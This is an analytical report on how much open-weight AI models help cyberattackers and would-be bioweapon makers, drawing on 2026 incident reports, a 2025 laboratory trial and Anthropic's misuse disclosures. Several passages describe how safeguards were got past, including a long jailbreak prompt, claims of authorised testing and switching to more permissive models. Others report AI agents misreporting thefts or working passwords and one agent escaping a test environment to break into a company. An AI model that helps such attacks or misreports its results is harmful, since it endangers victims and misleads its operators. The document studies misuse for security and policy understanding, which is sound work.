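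Old models also become less useful to attackers, though unevenly, as defenders use similar models to fix their code. In biology the decline may be much slower, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software. A model's advice stays useful until society improves other protections, such as vaccines or checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

The danger of a release therefore depends partly on when it happens. Tse and colleagues measure a model's risk against society's ability to withstand it, so weights too dangerous to publish today may be acceptable later. A developer can always publish a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out, which is a reason to wait when the risk is uncertain. But while developers wait, defenders who need a model they can run and adapt themselves must use an older one.

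## What a cyberattacker still needs besides a model

Premise 3 of the argument that containment has failed is that having a model like GLM-5.3 is enough, or nearly enough, to cause grave harm. Whether this is true matters a great deal, because Z.AI cannot recall the model. Critics reply that an attacker needs many things no model provides. By December 2026, investigators had documented enough real attacks involving AI to test that reply.

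### A flaw, a foothold and a serious loss

Elze (2026), writing for the security consultancy TrustedSec in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, thinks few attackers need Mythos Preview, though he accepts that it is very good at finding flaws and helps to exploit them. A ransomware gang, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, can get in with a bought password, a deceptive email or a known flaw the victim never fixed.

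Software has always contained far more flaws than attackers use. Some can be exploited only in a laboratory, and many are useful only to someone already inside the network. In Elze's view, the flaws that matter are those an attacker can reach in a real network at an acceptable cost.

Even a usable flaw only gets the attacker in. SpecterOps' *Mythos, Machine-Speed Exploitation, and the Growing Importance of Identity Attack Paths* (2026) describes flaws as global and attack paths as local. A flaw in a popular product exists wherever people run that product in the affected configuration, but what an intruder can do next depends on how each organisation has set up its accounts, permissions and connections. The same flaw may lead nowhere in one company but give access, within a few steps, to the systems another company depends on.

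A simple model shows how strong this argument is. Suppose an attacker tries N targets, and an attack has to get through five stages with chances of success p₁ to p₅. The expected number of serious losses is:

E = N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, about 3% of attacks succeed. A model that made the first stage certain would only double that. A model that raised all five chances to 70% would make success more than five times as likely, and one that let the attacker try ten times as many targets would produce ten times as many losses. The counter-argument is therefore strong for a model that only finds and exploits flaws, but weaker for one that helps throughout the attack or lets the attacker try many more targets.

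Elze and SpecterOps both concede part of this. Elze expects models to shorten the time between when a flaw is announced and when criminals use it. SpecterOps points out that AI can make a network more dangerous without creating new paths through it, by giving attackers more chances to use the existing ones.

### What a model supplies at each stage

An attacker first needs a way into the target's systems. A model can scan the internet for exposed systems, write convincing emails, try leaked passwords and build exploits for published flaws, but one of those systems has to be vulnerable or one of the passwords has to work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them automatically downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys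 that developers had left in the code. Most of the group's break-ins began with credentials that someone had already exposed or lost.

Most attackers do without new flaws, but some attacks already use them. A French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and it worked on at least four sites. Another group, whose members included two Chinese undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock, and one of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible new ones in a month. Neither the activist nor the group used a Mythos-class model.

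After getting in, an attacker often controls only an ordinary account and needs administrator rights. Getting them is in large part a search for stored passwords and insecure settings, which models do quickly. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An attacker with a model still depends on the victim having left such passwords or settings exposed.

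Many attackers get this speed from ARTEX, a free scaffold for penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user sets a goal, and AI agents (models that work through a task step by step with tools) plan and carry out the attack. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), a developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July, and attackers were using it within weeks. The developer closed the project in October, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies of the code, which makes a scaffold like this as hard to recall as a set of model weights.

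The attacker next has to move from the first machine to more valuable ones. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) covers criminals working with two ransomware gangs, INC and The Gentlemen. Their AI agents carried out the intrusions while a person reviewed every step. Reused passwords helped them most. At one victim, a single password gave access to the remote-access system, the servers, the backups and the software that managed the company's security. An agent can try a password on every system within minutes, but it gains little if each system has a different one.

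Attackers also have to avoid detection, and models can both help and hurt them. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. But the FBI warned in November that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, although its speed leaves defenders little time to respond, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The records of the INC and Gentlemen operators show mixed results against the security software that large companies use. Agents also make mistakes that a careful intruder would not. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that Claude changed a firewall's settings at an Australian utility, after which nobody could reach the firewall.

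Finally, the attacker has to turn access into money or useful intelligence. Models can pick out valuable stolen files, but criminals still have to sell data, launder payments or frighten a victim into paying. One ARTEX user set agents to steal cryptocurrency and earned nothing. The agents found serious flaws, but IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that they sometimes mistook a successful server response for a successful theft.

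Access to a target's systems often brings less than the attacker hoped for. Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Hacker Uses AI to Plan Cyberattacks Against More Than 20 Organizations* describes an affiliate of the Aurora ransomware gang who used an AI coding assistant. An affiliate carries out attacks with a gang's software, usually for a share of the ransom. This affiliate gained extensive access at 17 targets, but only four appeared on the website where Aurora names its victims. More than four may have suffered serious losses, because gangs often leave out victims who pay.

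### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. People chose the targets, built the scaffold and stepped in at a handful of decision points. They got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Claude looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude also reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

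Anthropic named no victims, and outsiders cannot check its estimate. In its September 2026 report, the company says that attackers of every kind it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, have since adopted the same way of working. In most of the cyber operations the report covers, agents carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

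The model's share of the work is a poor measure of the damage, though. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports the security company TrendAI's analysis of more than 200 sessions between a Russian-speaking criminal and Google's Gemini. The criminal wrote 11% of the text, and Gemini wrote the other 89%, including all the code. When defenders' software began to block the criminal's connections, Gemini moved the whole operation to a new server in six minutes. But the operation controlled only eight computers, all in one dental clinic.

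### The 3AM attack on British schools

The attack on a group of British schools in September 2026 is harder to interpret because the investigators never saw a model. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu reports that the security company Bitdefender attributes the attack to an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang. Baciu infers that a person chose each task and a language model handled the retries when a command failed.

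The main evidence that the attacker used a model is the timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it after 41 seconds, changed one part of it 49 seconds later, and replaced it with a completely different one 47 seconds after that. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. All nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, whereas a new task took minutes. The attacker's instructions to the schools' backup software also did not match its manual, which is typical of a model writing from memory.

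Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it does not know which model the attacker used, or whether a person was copying commands between a chatbot and the network. A person with several prepared versions of a command might also produce some of these timings.

Nobody knows how the attacker got in. The first recorded activity, on 10 September, was the theft of passwords from the backup system. Nine days later the attacker linked three of the schools' separate networks within about three hours, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, then reached 50 machines and encrypted 37. Linking the networks was repetitive configuration work in which one wrong detail stops everything, and Baciu thinks a model suits such work well. Bitdefender found nothing new in the attacker's tools and nothing that required skills the gang lacked. If a model was involved, it probably saved time rather than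 enabling a new kind of attack.

### The Rhysida affiliate

The security company CloudSEK found another affiliate's tools, stolen data and working notes on a server the affiliate had left open to the internet. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) explains that the affiliate, who worked with the Rhysida gang, used a free coding agent to survey targets, write tools and keep track of each operation. Each new session of the agent used the notes to see what access it already had and what it must not do, such as test stolen passwords without the affiliate's approval. The affiliate chose the targets and approved other sensitive steps.

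Most of what they tried failed. They scanned hundreds of thousands of British internet addresses for one flaw but could not confirm any vulnerable systems. They built an exploit for another flaw but never found a target for it. Several rounds of password guessing produced no working logins. These failures support Elze's point that a method of attack is of little use without a system that is open to it.

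The successful attacks used leaked passwords for remote-access systems that lacked multi-factor authentication, a default password at a forestry company, and an unpatched flaw in a data-analysis product. The flaw caused the most damage by giving the operator access to the databases connected to the product, including identity, tax and bank records at an Asian logistics company.

CloudSEK also thinks this operator was probably behind the theft of files from a Brazilian court. The notes show a login attempt there that stopped when the system asked for a second proof of identity, and Rhysida listed the court as a victim the following month. The court confirmed a leak, but how the attacker got in is only inferred. The operator's background is also disputed. CloudSEK points to Russian-language notes, while the security company Hunt.io had attributed overlapping activity to a Chinese-speaking group.

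### Operation Snowball

The clearest example of an agent working with little supervision is an attack on a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear Labs, which published its findings on 8 November, discovered more than 70 session transcripts in the attacker's working folder, which was open on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent ran for more than two weeks on DeepSeek Flash, one of DeepSeek's cheaper models.

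The operator gave the agent a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters, which told it to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contain no refusals. After that, the operator sent brief messages that chose which part of the network to attack, put three machines off-limits, asked about particular flaws, and otherwise mostly told the agent to continue or stop. The agent did the rest of the work, trying another method when security software blocked one and writing a replacement when the software blocked a tool for passing traffic through the network.

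The agent got in through a flaw in Cisco telephone software that Cisco had fixed in August, then moved on through much older flaws. A database of patient records still had its default password. The agent therefore succeeded with a model well below the frontier and without using any flaw unknown to the software's makers.

How much the agent took is uncertain. It reported access to millions of patient records, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that Malbear did not say in its post whether it had checked these claims with the victims or whether the attack reached all 13 organisations. Other agents have reported thefts that never happened. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, says the agent did more in two weeks than its operator could have done without a team, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*. Her opinion is informed, but nobody has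 seen the same operator work without an agent.

### Low yields at low cost

In the Rhysida and Snowball cases, and in most ShinyHunters intrusions, attackers got in through weaknesses that defenders knew how to fix, which supports Elze. A company that had installed the Cisco fix in August would have closed the route the Snowball agent used, whatever model the agent ran on.

An attacker still needs a weakness to exploit, but weaknesses are plentiful, and agents can look for them in many places at once. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a campaign that automated its work with six AI tools, each with its own role. Starting from a flaw that had been public since December 2025, the campaign took more than 50,000 passwords and access keys from over 400 organisations. The logs investigators recovered covered only ten days.

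Most attempts fail, as the table of six campaigns shows. Vapor Panda is the security company CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* explains that in the ConnectWise case, attackers used a compromised backup service to target its customers' Microsoft accounts. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a different free scaffold. Check Point, a security company, found the other three campaigns in the records of ten badly secured ARTEX servers, and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026) gives details of its findings.

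| Campaign | Attempted or taken | Result | Yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations | At least 9 compromised | About 4.5% | iAfrica |
| ConnectWise customers | More than 2,250 customers | At least 162 compromised | About 7% | iAfrica |
| DeepSeek agent | 460 targets | 3 systems compromised | 0.7% | IANS |
| iPhone app certificates | More than 300 stolen | 3 usable | 1% or less | Spider's Web |
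| Game accounts | More than 190,000 logins stolen | About 6,000 still valid, judging by a sample | 3.3% | Spider's Web |
| Cryptocurrency theft | 292 objectives | No money | 0% | IT-Online |

Low yields protect victims only if attempts are expensive. An attack pays when p × V > c, where p is the chance of success, V is what a success brings in and c is the cost per target. Check Point estimated that the models used in the certificate thefts cost $700 to $1,500 in total. The agents attacked ten services, so the models cost $70 to $150 per service. At $150 per target, an attacker who succeeds once in a hundred attempts breaks even if a success brings in $15,000. This calculation leaves out servers, the attacker's time and the risk of arrest, but these will be modest for many criminals. Some don't pay for the model either, because they use stolen access keys.

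Attacks can also do serious damage without any new technique. According to iAfrica, one attacker used ARTEX and Claude agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police also arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations that took about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the attacker got into two of the banks through a loan-inquiry service for brokers and a mobile system for employees. A human attacker might not have thought these systems worth the time, but they are the kind of neglected systems that the FBI says ARTEX is good at finding.

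Restricting the best models would have prevented few of these attacks. The ten servers Check Point described mostly used Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. Safeguards interfered only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to a more permissive Chinese model. Other attackers didn't have to switch. When Claude refused to continue an attack on a live system, one opened a new session, claimed to have permission and got the help, according to Help Net Security. Attackers already have these models, which are good enough for attacking networks with ordinary weaknesses.

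The restrictions may matter more for better-defended targets. An organisation that has fixed its known flaws, changed its default passwords and required a second proof of identity leaves an attacker fewer ways in, so new flaws and the models best at exploiting them become more useful to the attacker. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the closed models at building complete exploits. The scarcity of models that can build them therefore gives the most protection to organisations that already look after their systems, and much less to a school or clinic that does not.

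### What incident reports can show

Nearly everything known about these attacks comes from companies with something to sell. Bitdefender, Check Point, CloudSEK and CrowdStrike sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit when AI makes attackers look more dangerous. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. The sceptics have interests too. TrustedSec advises companies on security, and SpecterOps sells software for finding attack paths. Malbear Labs, however, is a non-profit organisation, according to Știrile ProTV. Still, the firms' accounts often include details that don't help their case, such as Check Point's finding that the cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing.

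The sample is a bigger problem, because it may make attackers seem more reliant on ordinary weaknesses than they are. Investigators learned about the Rhysida affiliate, Operation Snowball, the Aurora affiliate and the campaigns Check Point described because the attackers had left servers or folders open. In the case IANS describes, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found that the agent itself had exposed the operation by starting a file server in its home directory. People who make such mistakes may be less skilled than average, and so may achieve less and rely more on known weaknesses. A careful group that uses a private copy of an open-weight model to exploit new flaws would be much harder to find.

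Anthropic's cases come from its own customers' traffic and include more capable groups. But Anthropic sees only what passes through its service, and it chose the most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical. Neither kind of report can show what share of cyberattacks involve AI.

Counts of tools are also easy to misread. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the public. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, about 650 belonged to two blocks of identical machines, leaving roughly 815 that look distinct. Only 155 of the 1,465 also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the rest may belong to people testing their own systems, and even a real break-in need not be a crime. Help Net Security reports that a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from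 a test environment and accidentally broke into the software company WorkOS.

News reports can present attempted attacks as successful ones. Infosecurity Magazine's article on the FBI warning says the ConnectWise attack enabled access to more than 2,250 customers, but Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* quotes the FBI as describing "attempted authentication" against that number. The security company Huntress found that the attackers had compromised at least 162 customers, about a fourteenth of the larger figure.

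The best-known statistic has a similar weakness. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis. The headline presents 84% as a share of attacks, but the article gives it as the share of surveyed victims who experienced ransomware attacks in which criminals exploited AI. These two shares can differ widely. If 100 victims each suffered three attacks, and 84 of them had one attack that involved AI, then 84% of victims but only 28% of attacks would be linked to AI.

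Victims also have no clear way to know whether an attacker used a model. Bitdefender's specialists studied the commands from the 3AM attack second by second and could not be sure how the attacker had used one. Investigators often have to judge by style. IBM concluded that a language model had probably written Slopoly, its name for a malicious program, because the code had extensive comments, thorough error handling, well-named variables and a function that did nothing. Some human programmers write like that too, and a criminal can easily delete the comments.

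The share of cyberattacks that involve AI depends heavily on what counts as AI use. Baciu distinguishes attacks in which a model writes the malicious software, attacks in which people build the tools and use AI to work faster, and attacks in which AI runs the intrusion. An attack in which a criminal has a chatbot correct the spelling of a ransom note would fit none of these categories well, but a broad survey question could still count it. As more people use AI for everyday work, the share of attacks that involve it will approach 100%, even if AI makes no difference to the outcome.

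Uplift is the figure that matters for premise 3, but incident reports measure it poorly. Anthropic tries to judge it by the speed, scale and depth of each operation, and says that campaigns now run by one person would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but it rests on expert judgement without a comparison group. The INC and Rhysida gangs were operating before their affiliates used agents, so researchers could compare how many victims the same affiliates had before and after the change, and how much they took from each. This would give a much better estimate than counting the attacks that involved AI.

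## Biological capability and the steps to a weapon

Investigators can learn something from real cyberattacks, even though incident reports measure uplift poorly. No publicly known biological attack has involved help from an AI model, so the evidence on biology comes from tests of models, one large laboratory trial and a developer's account of how some customers used its models.

People use "biological capability" to mean four different abilities. Models can recall facts about organisms and diseases. They can also help with laboratory problems, for example by suggesting why an experiment failed. Specialised models can design biological sequences, the strings of DNA or protein building blocks that determine what an organism or molecule does. The fourth is doing the physical work of growing cells, handling samples and running equipment.

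Anyone can now download a general-purpose model with the first two abilities. Many design models are also free to download, though some owners restrict access to theirs. Physical work requires manual skill, which people can't download, so a model's usefulness there depends on how much an unskilled person can learn from it.

### Knowledge and advice in open-weight models

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models were better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Testers have to examine open-weight models to see how far this ability has spread.

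Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, did so in a 2026 study. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, says in an interview that the open-weight models they tested were quite comparable to frontier models. Removing the models' safeguards was easy and cheap, and she thinks many capable actors could do it. Guerra gives no scores in the interview, so there could still be a noticeable gap between the open-weight and frontier models.

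The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. The two testers may have asked different kinds of questions, but the difference in their results hardly matters to someone who runs GLM-5.2 privately.

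The comparison with Claude Opus is useful because Anthropic has judged how dangerous its own models are. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals in biology, Anthropic thinks Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic does not think the model crosses a higher threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons. If SaferAI is right, open-weight models are only months behind the models that Anthropic guards for this reason. However, Anthropic's judgement is cautious, and nobody has measured how much the model would help.

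Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models from ten developers. On prompts that SecureBio thinks models should refuse to answer for the general public, refusal rates varied by more than 90 percentage points across models. The test also includes 144 harmless prompts that models should answer, because a model that refuses all biology questions would be useless to scientists.

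Refusals can distort scores in biology, as they did on CyberBench. The developer of a model called Beam tried to avoid this when comparing it with twelve open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer used another model to count refusals separately from errors in the open-ended tasks. In the multiple-choice tests, some models copied a dollar sign literally into their answers and were scored as giving no answer even though their choice was clear. Small faults like this can make a model appear less capable than it is.

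Few developers test their open-weight models thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of such models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices they propose, and most met none. Outsiders therefore know much less about these models' biological capabilities than the number of releases might suggest.

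Distillation may also spread biological ability. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers it learns from contain little about those subjects. This makes it less likely that filters on a closed model limit what student models learn from it. Anthropic campaigns against distillation, though, so an independent test would be more convincing.

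### Models that design biological sequences

Design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce new ones. They are distinct from chatbots and have spread differently, since many come from universities. One of them, Evo 2, is open-weight, according to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*. Developers leave dangerous pathogens out of the training data, but researchers have shown that users can recover some of the missing knowledge.

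Scientists have used AI models to design new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. The result shows that designs made by a model can work in a laboratory, and RAND (2026) calls it a warning sign. But researchers can quickly test whether these designs work on bacteria in a dish, and they have no comparably quick test for how a new virus would spread among people.

Access to design tools is uneven. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says that pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies already keep many of their tools and data to themselves. She is more worried about the open tools and data from universities and research institutes. She also says that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

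General-purpose agents could make this uneven access matter less. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that agents may increasingly be able to imitate parts of a restricted tool using published papers and open-source software. Agents may also help users restore abilities that a developer removed.

Design tools usually require some expertise to operate, and agents may reduce that requirement too. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could take the first steps in using such tools. They recommend further tests of how well agents can design, which is harder than getting a program to run. Even with a good design, someone must still make the molecule or organism it describes.

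### The laboratory trial of 2025

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with that physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology.

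The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The three core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

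Nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. The trial's planners and outside forecasters had expected far more successes and a large benefit from the models.

| Share completing the core sequence | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

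The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the group with models had completed the step.

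Assembling DNA was harder. The models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner is unlikely to notice such errors. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a sample better than written advice can.

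Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that an AI model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Under their statistical model, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62, a range that includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial benefit. The probability that AI models help at all was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it carries less weight than a planned one.

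### What the trial leaves open

Nine successes are too few to rule out a large effect. For the core sequence alone, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial would have had a 73% chance of detecting an effect if models had tripled the odds of success. Tripled odds would have meant about 17% of people finishing instead of 6.6%.

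The models used in the trial are also old. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in August 2025, near the end of the trial. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, has about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, a closed model released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably more capable in general than the models the participants used, though that does not establish how well it would teach laboratory work. Hong and colleagues add that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task the models in the trial did badly.

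Nobody appears to have published a comparable randomised trial with models from 2026. Such a trial would need more participants or easier tasks, because the same number of people and the same low success rate would produce another wide interval.

The participants were mostly undergraduates and worked alone. Four hours of general training in using models may not have been enough, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for advice. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone probably would not have closed the gap. Trained biologists can ask better questions and recognise bad answers, so the trial cannot show how much a model would help them.

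In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants started with a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set up equipment, as a real attacker would. The trial also separated the tasks and simplified some of them, so even a participant who completed all three core tasks would not have shown that they could run the whole process alone. However, participants had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study the tasks at home, while an attacker could take years.

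More than half of the trial participants without AI models learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. Some practical barriers may therefore be lower than experts think, with or without AI.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have an interest in the result, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but, according to Hong and colleagues, no authority over the design. The main outcome was also publicly registered before the trial began, which made it harder for anyone to choose a convenient measure later.

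### Materials, production, delivery and intent

Making and using a biological weapon takes more than laboratory skill. Guerra describes information from a model as one small step on a long pathway. Someone would still have to obtain materials, build and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Each stage can fail even if the earlier ones succeed.

Materials are the most tangible barrier because suppliers can check orders and customers, a control that does not depend on any AI model. Production requires a suitable place to work and enough working agent. Delivery is a separate problem because an agent that survives in a laboratory may do little harm outside it. These stages also expose an attacker to accidents and discovery.

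A person must also want to cause mass death. Few people do, and many violent groups want to control territory or win supporters, goals that an epidemic could undermine. AI models might weaken this barrier too. RAND includes motivation among the things AI could affect, because someone who believes an attack is feasible may be more willing to attempt it. No trial has tested this, and it would be hard to test ethically.

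Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is the best-known example of a group that had both the intent to kill and substantial resources. In the early 1990s it had its own laboratories, scientifically trained members and a fortune usually put at hundreds of millions of dollars. It repeatedly tried to spread a toxin and anthrax bacteria in and around Tokyo, but none of these attacks is known to have killed anyone. Later genetic analysis of bacteria from one release matched a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. In 1995 the group killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, a chemical weapon.

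Sceptics reasonably conclude from Aum's failure that money and scientific training do not guarantee a working biological weapon. But the failure is less reassuring if it came partly from mistakes a better adviser would have caught. A capable model might have pointed out some of them, though it could not have supplied the practice or facilities the group lacked. One group's failure is also weak evidence of how others would do, especially a state with experienced specialists.

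### How far models might wear down the skill barrier

Some researchers think models can already take people much further than the laboratory trial suggests. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models can guide motivated users through the development of a biological weapon. They divide the process into elements needed for success and assess the guidance that models gave them. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) makes a similar claim about technical guidance for engineering pathogens.

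The trial does not refute either claim, because a beginner may be unable to follow good guidance. But it does show why good guidance from a model is weak evidence of uplift. The models in the trial had also done well on written biology tests, and the people using them still mostly failed.

A modest benefit at each stage could add up, however. Suppose a project has five stages and a person has a 20% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If a model multiplies the chance at every stage by r, the overall chance becomes:

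P = (0.2 × r)⁵

The table applies the estimate for a typical task in the trial, and the two ends of its interval, to this imaginary project.

| Benefit at each stage (r) | Chance of completing all five stages |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 (no model) | 1 in 3,100 |
| 1.42 | 1 in 540 |
| 2.62 | 1 in 25 |

The results range from a clear hindrance to a very large benefit, so the trial cannot settle the question for a long project. The calculation probably exaggerates the compounding because it assumes that the stages are independent and that a model helps equally with all of them, including obtaining materials, which the trial did not test. Hong and colleagues also estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the core sequence, whereas compounding 1.42 over three tasks would give about 2.9.

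Even a small chance of success matters if the harm is large enough. RAND's 2026 strategy for biological defence covers events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which killed a confirmed 7 million people. A pandemic ten times as deadly would kill about 70 million. If the chance of one occurring in a given year were 1 in 700, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, although most years would have no such pandemic.

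The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives an estimate of the same order of magnitude. It suggests that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons might cause 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, but stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The estimate assumes an ability that Hong and colleagues did not find in mid-2025 models. The post also does not conclude that developers should never publish such models, since the models might reduce other risks.

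### Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026

The trial's participants were beginners, but trained scientists have the best access to materials and equipment. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which such scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The company said it knew of no earlier public disclosure of this kind by a private company. It did not claim that the researchers meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

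In one case Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have given a mosquito-borne virus new or stronger properties, which could help with vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application described the work as civilian, but a military research institute was going to do it. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

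The platform's operator had already been sending blocked requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days and reconfigured the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Anthropic also saw signs that the virus research had continued. Its filter had worked as intended on its own model but did not stop the platform's customers from getting help elsewhere.

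Filters made more difference in another case. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with analysing data and planning studies. It also thinks the research group probably had physical samples of the virus, which no model could have provided.

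The other three cases show how hard it is to decide what to block. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the filter let the request through. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mainly for stated medical purposes, and one told it to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The filter mostly let this work through too, because Anthropic had built it to stop novices from making known weapons.

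Even the people working on a weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A model that helps with one experiment is even less likely to detect the purpose of the whole programme.

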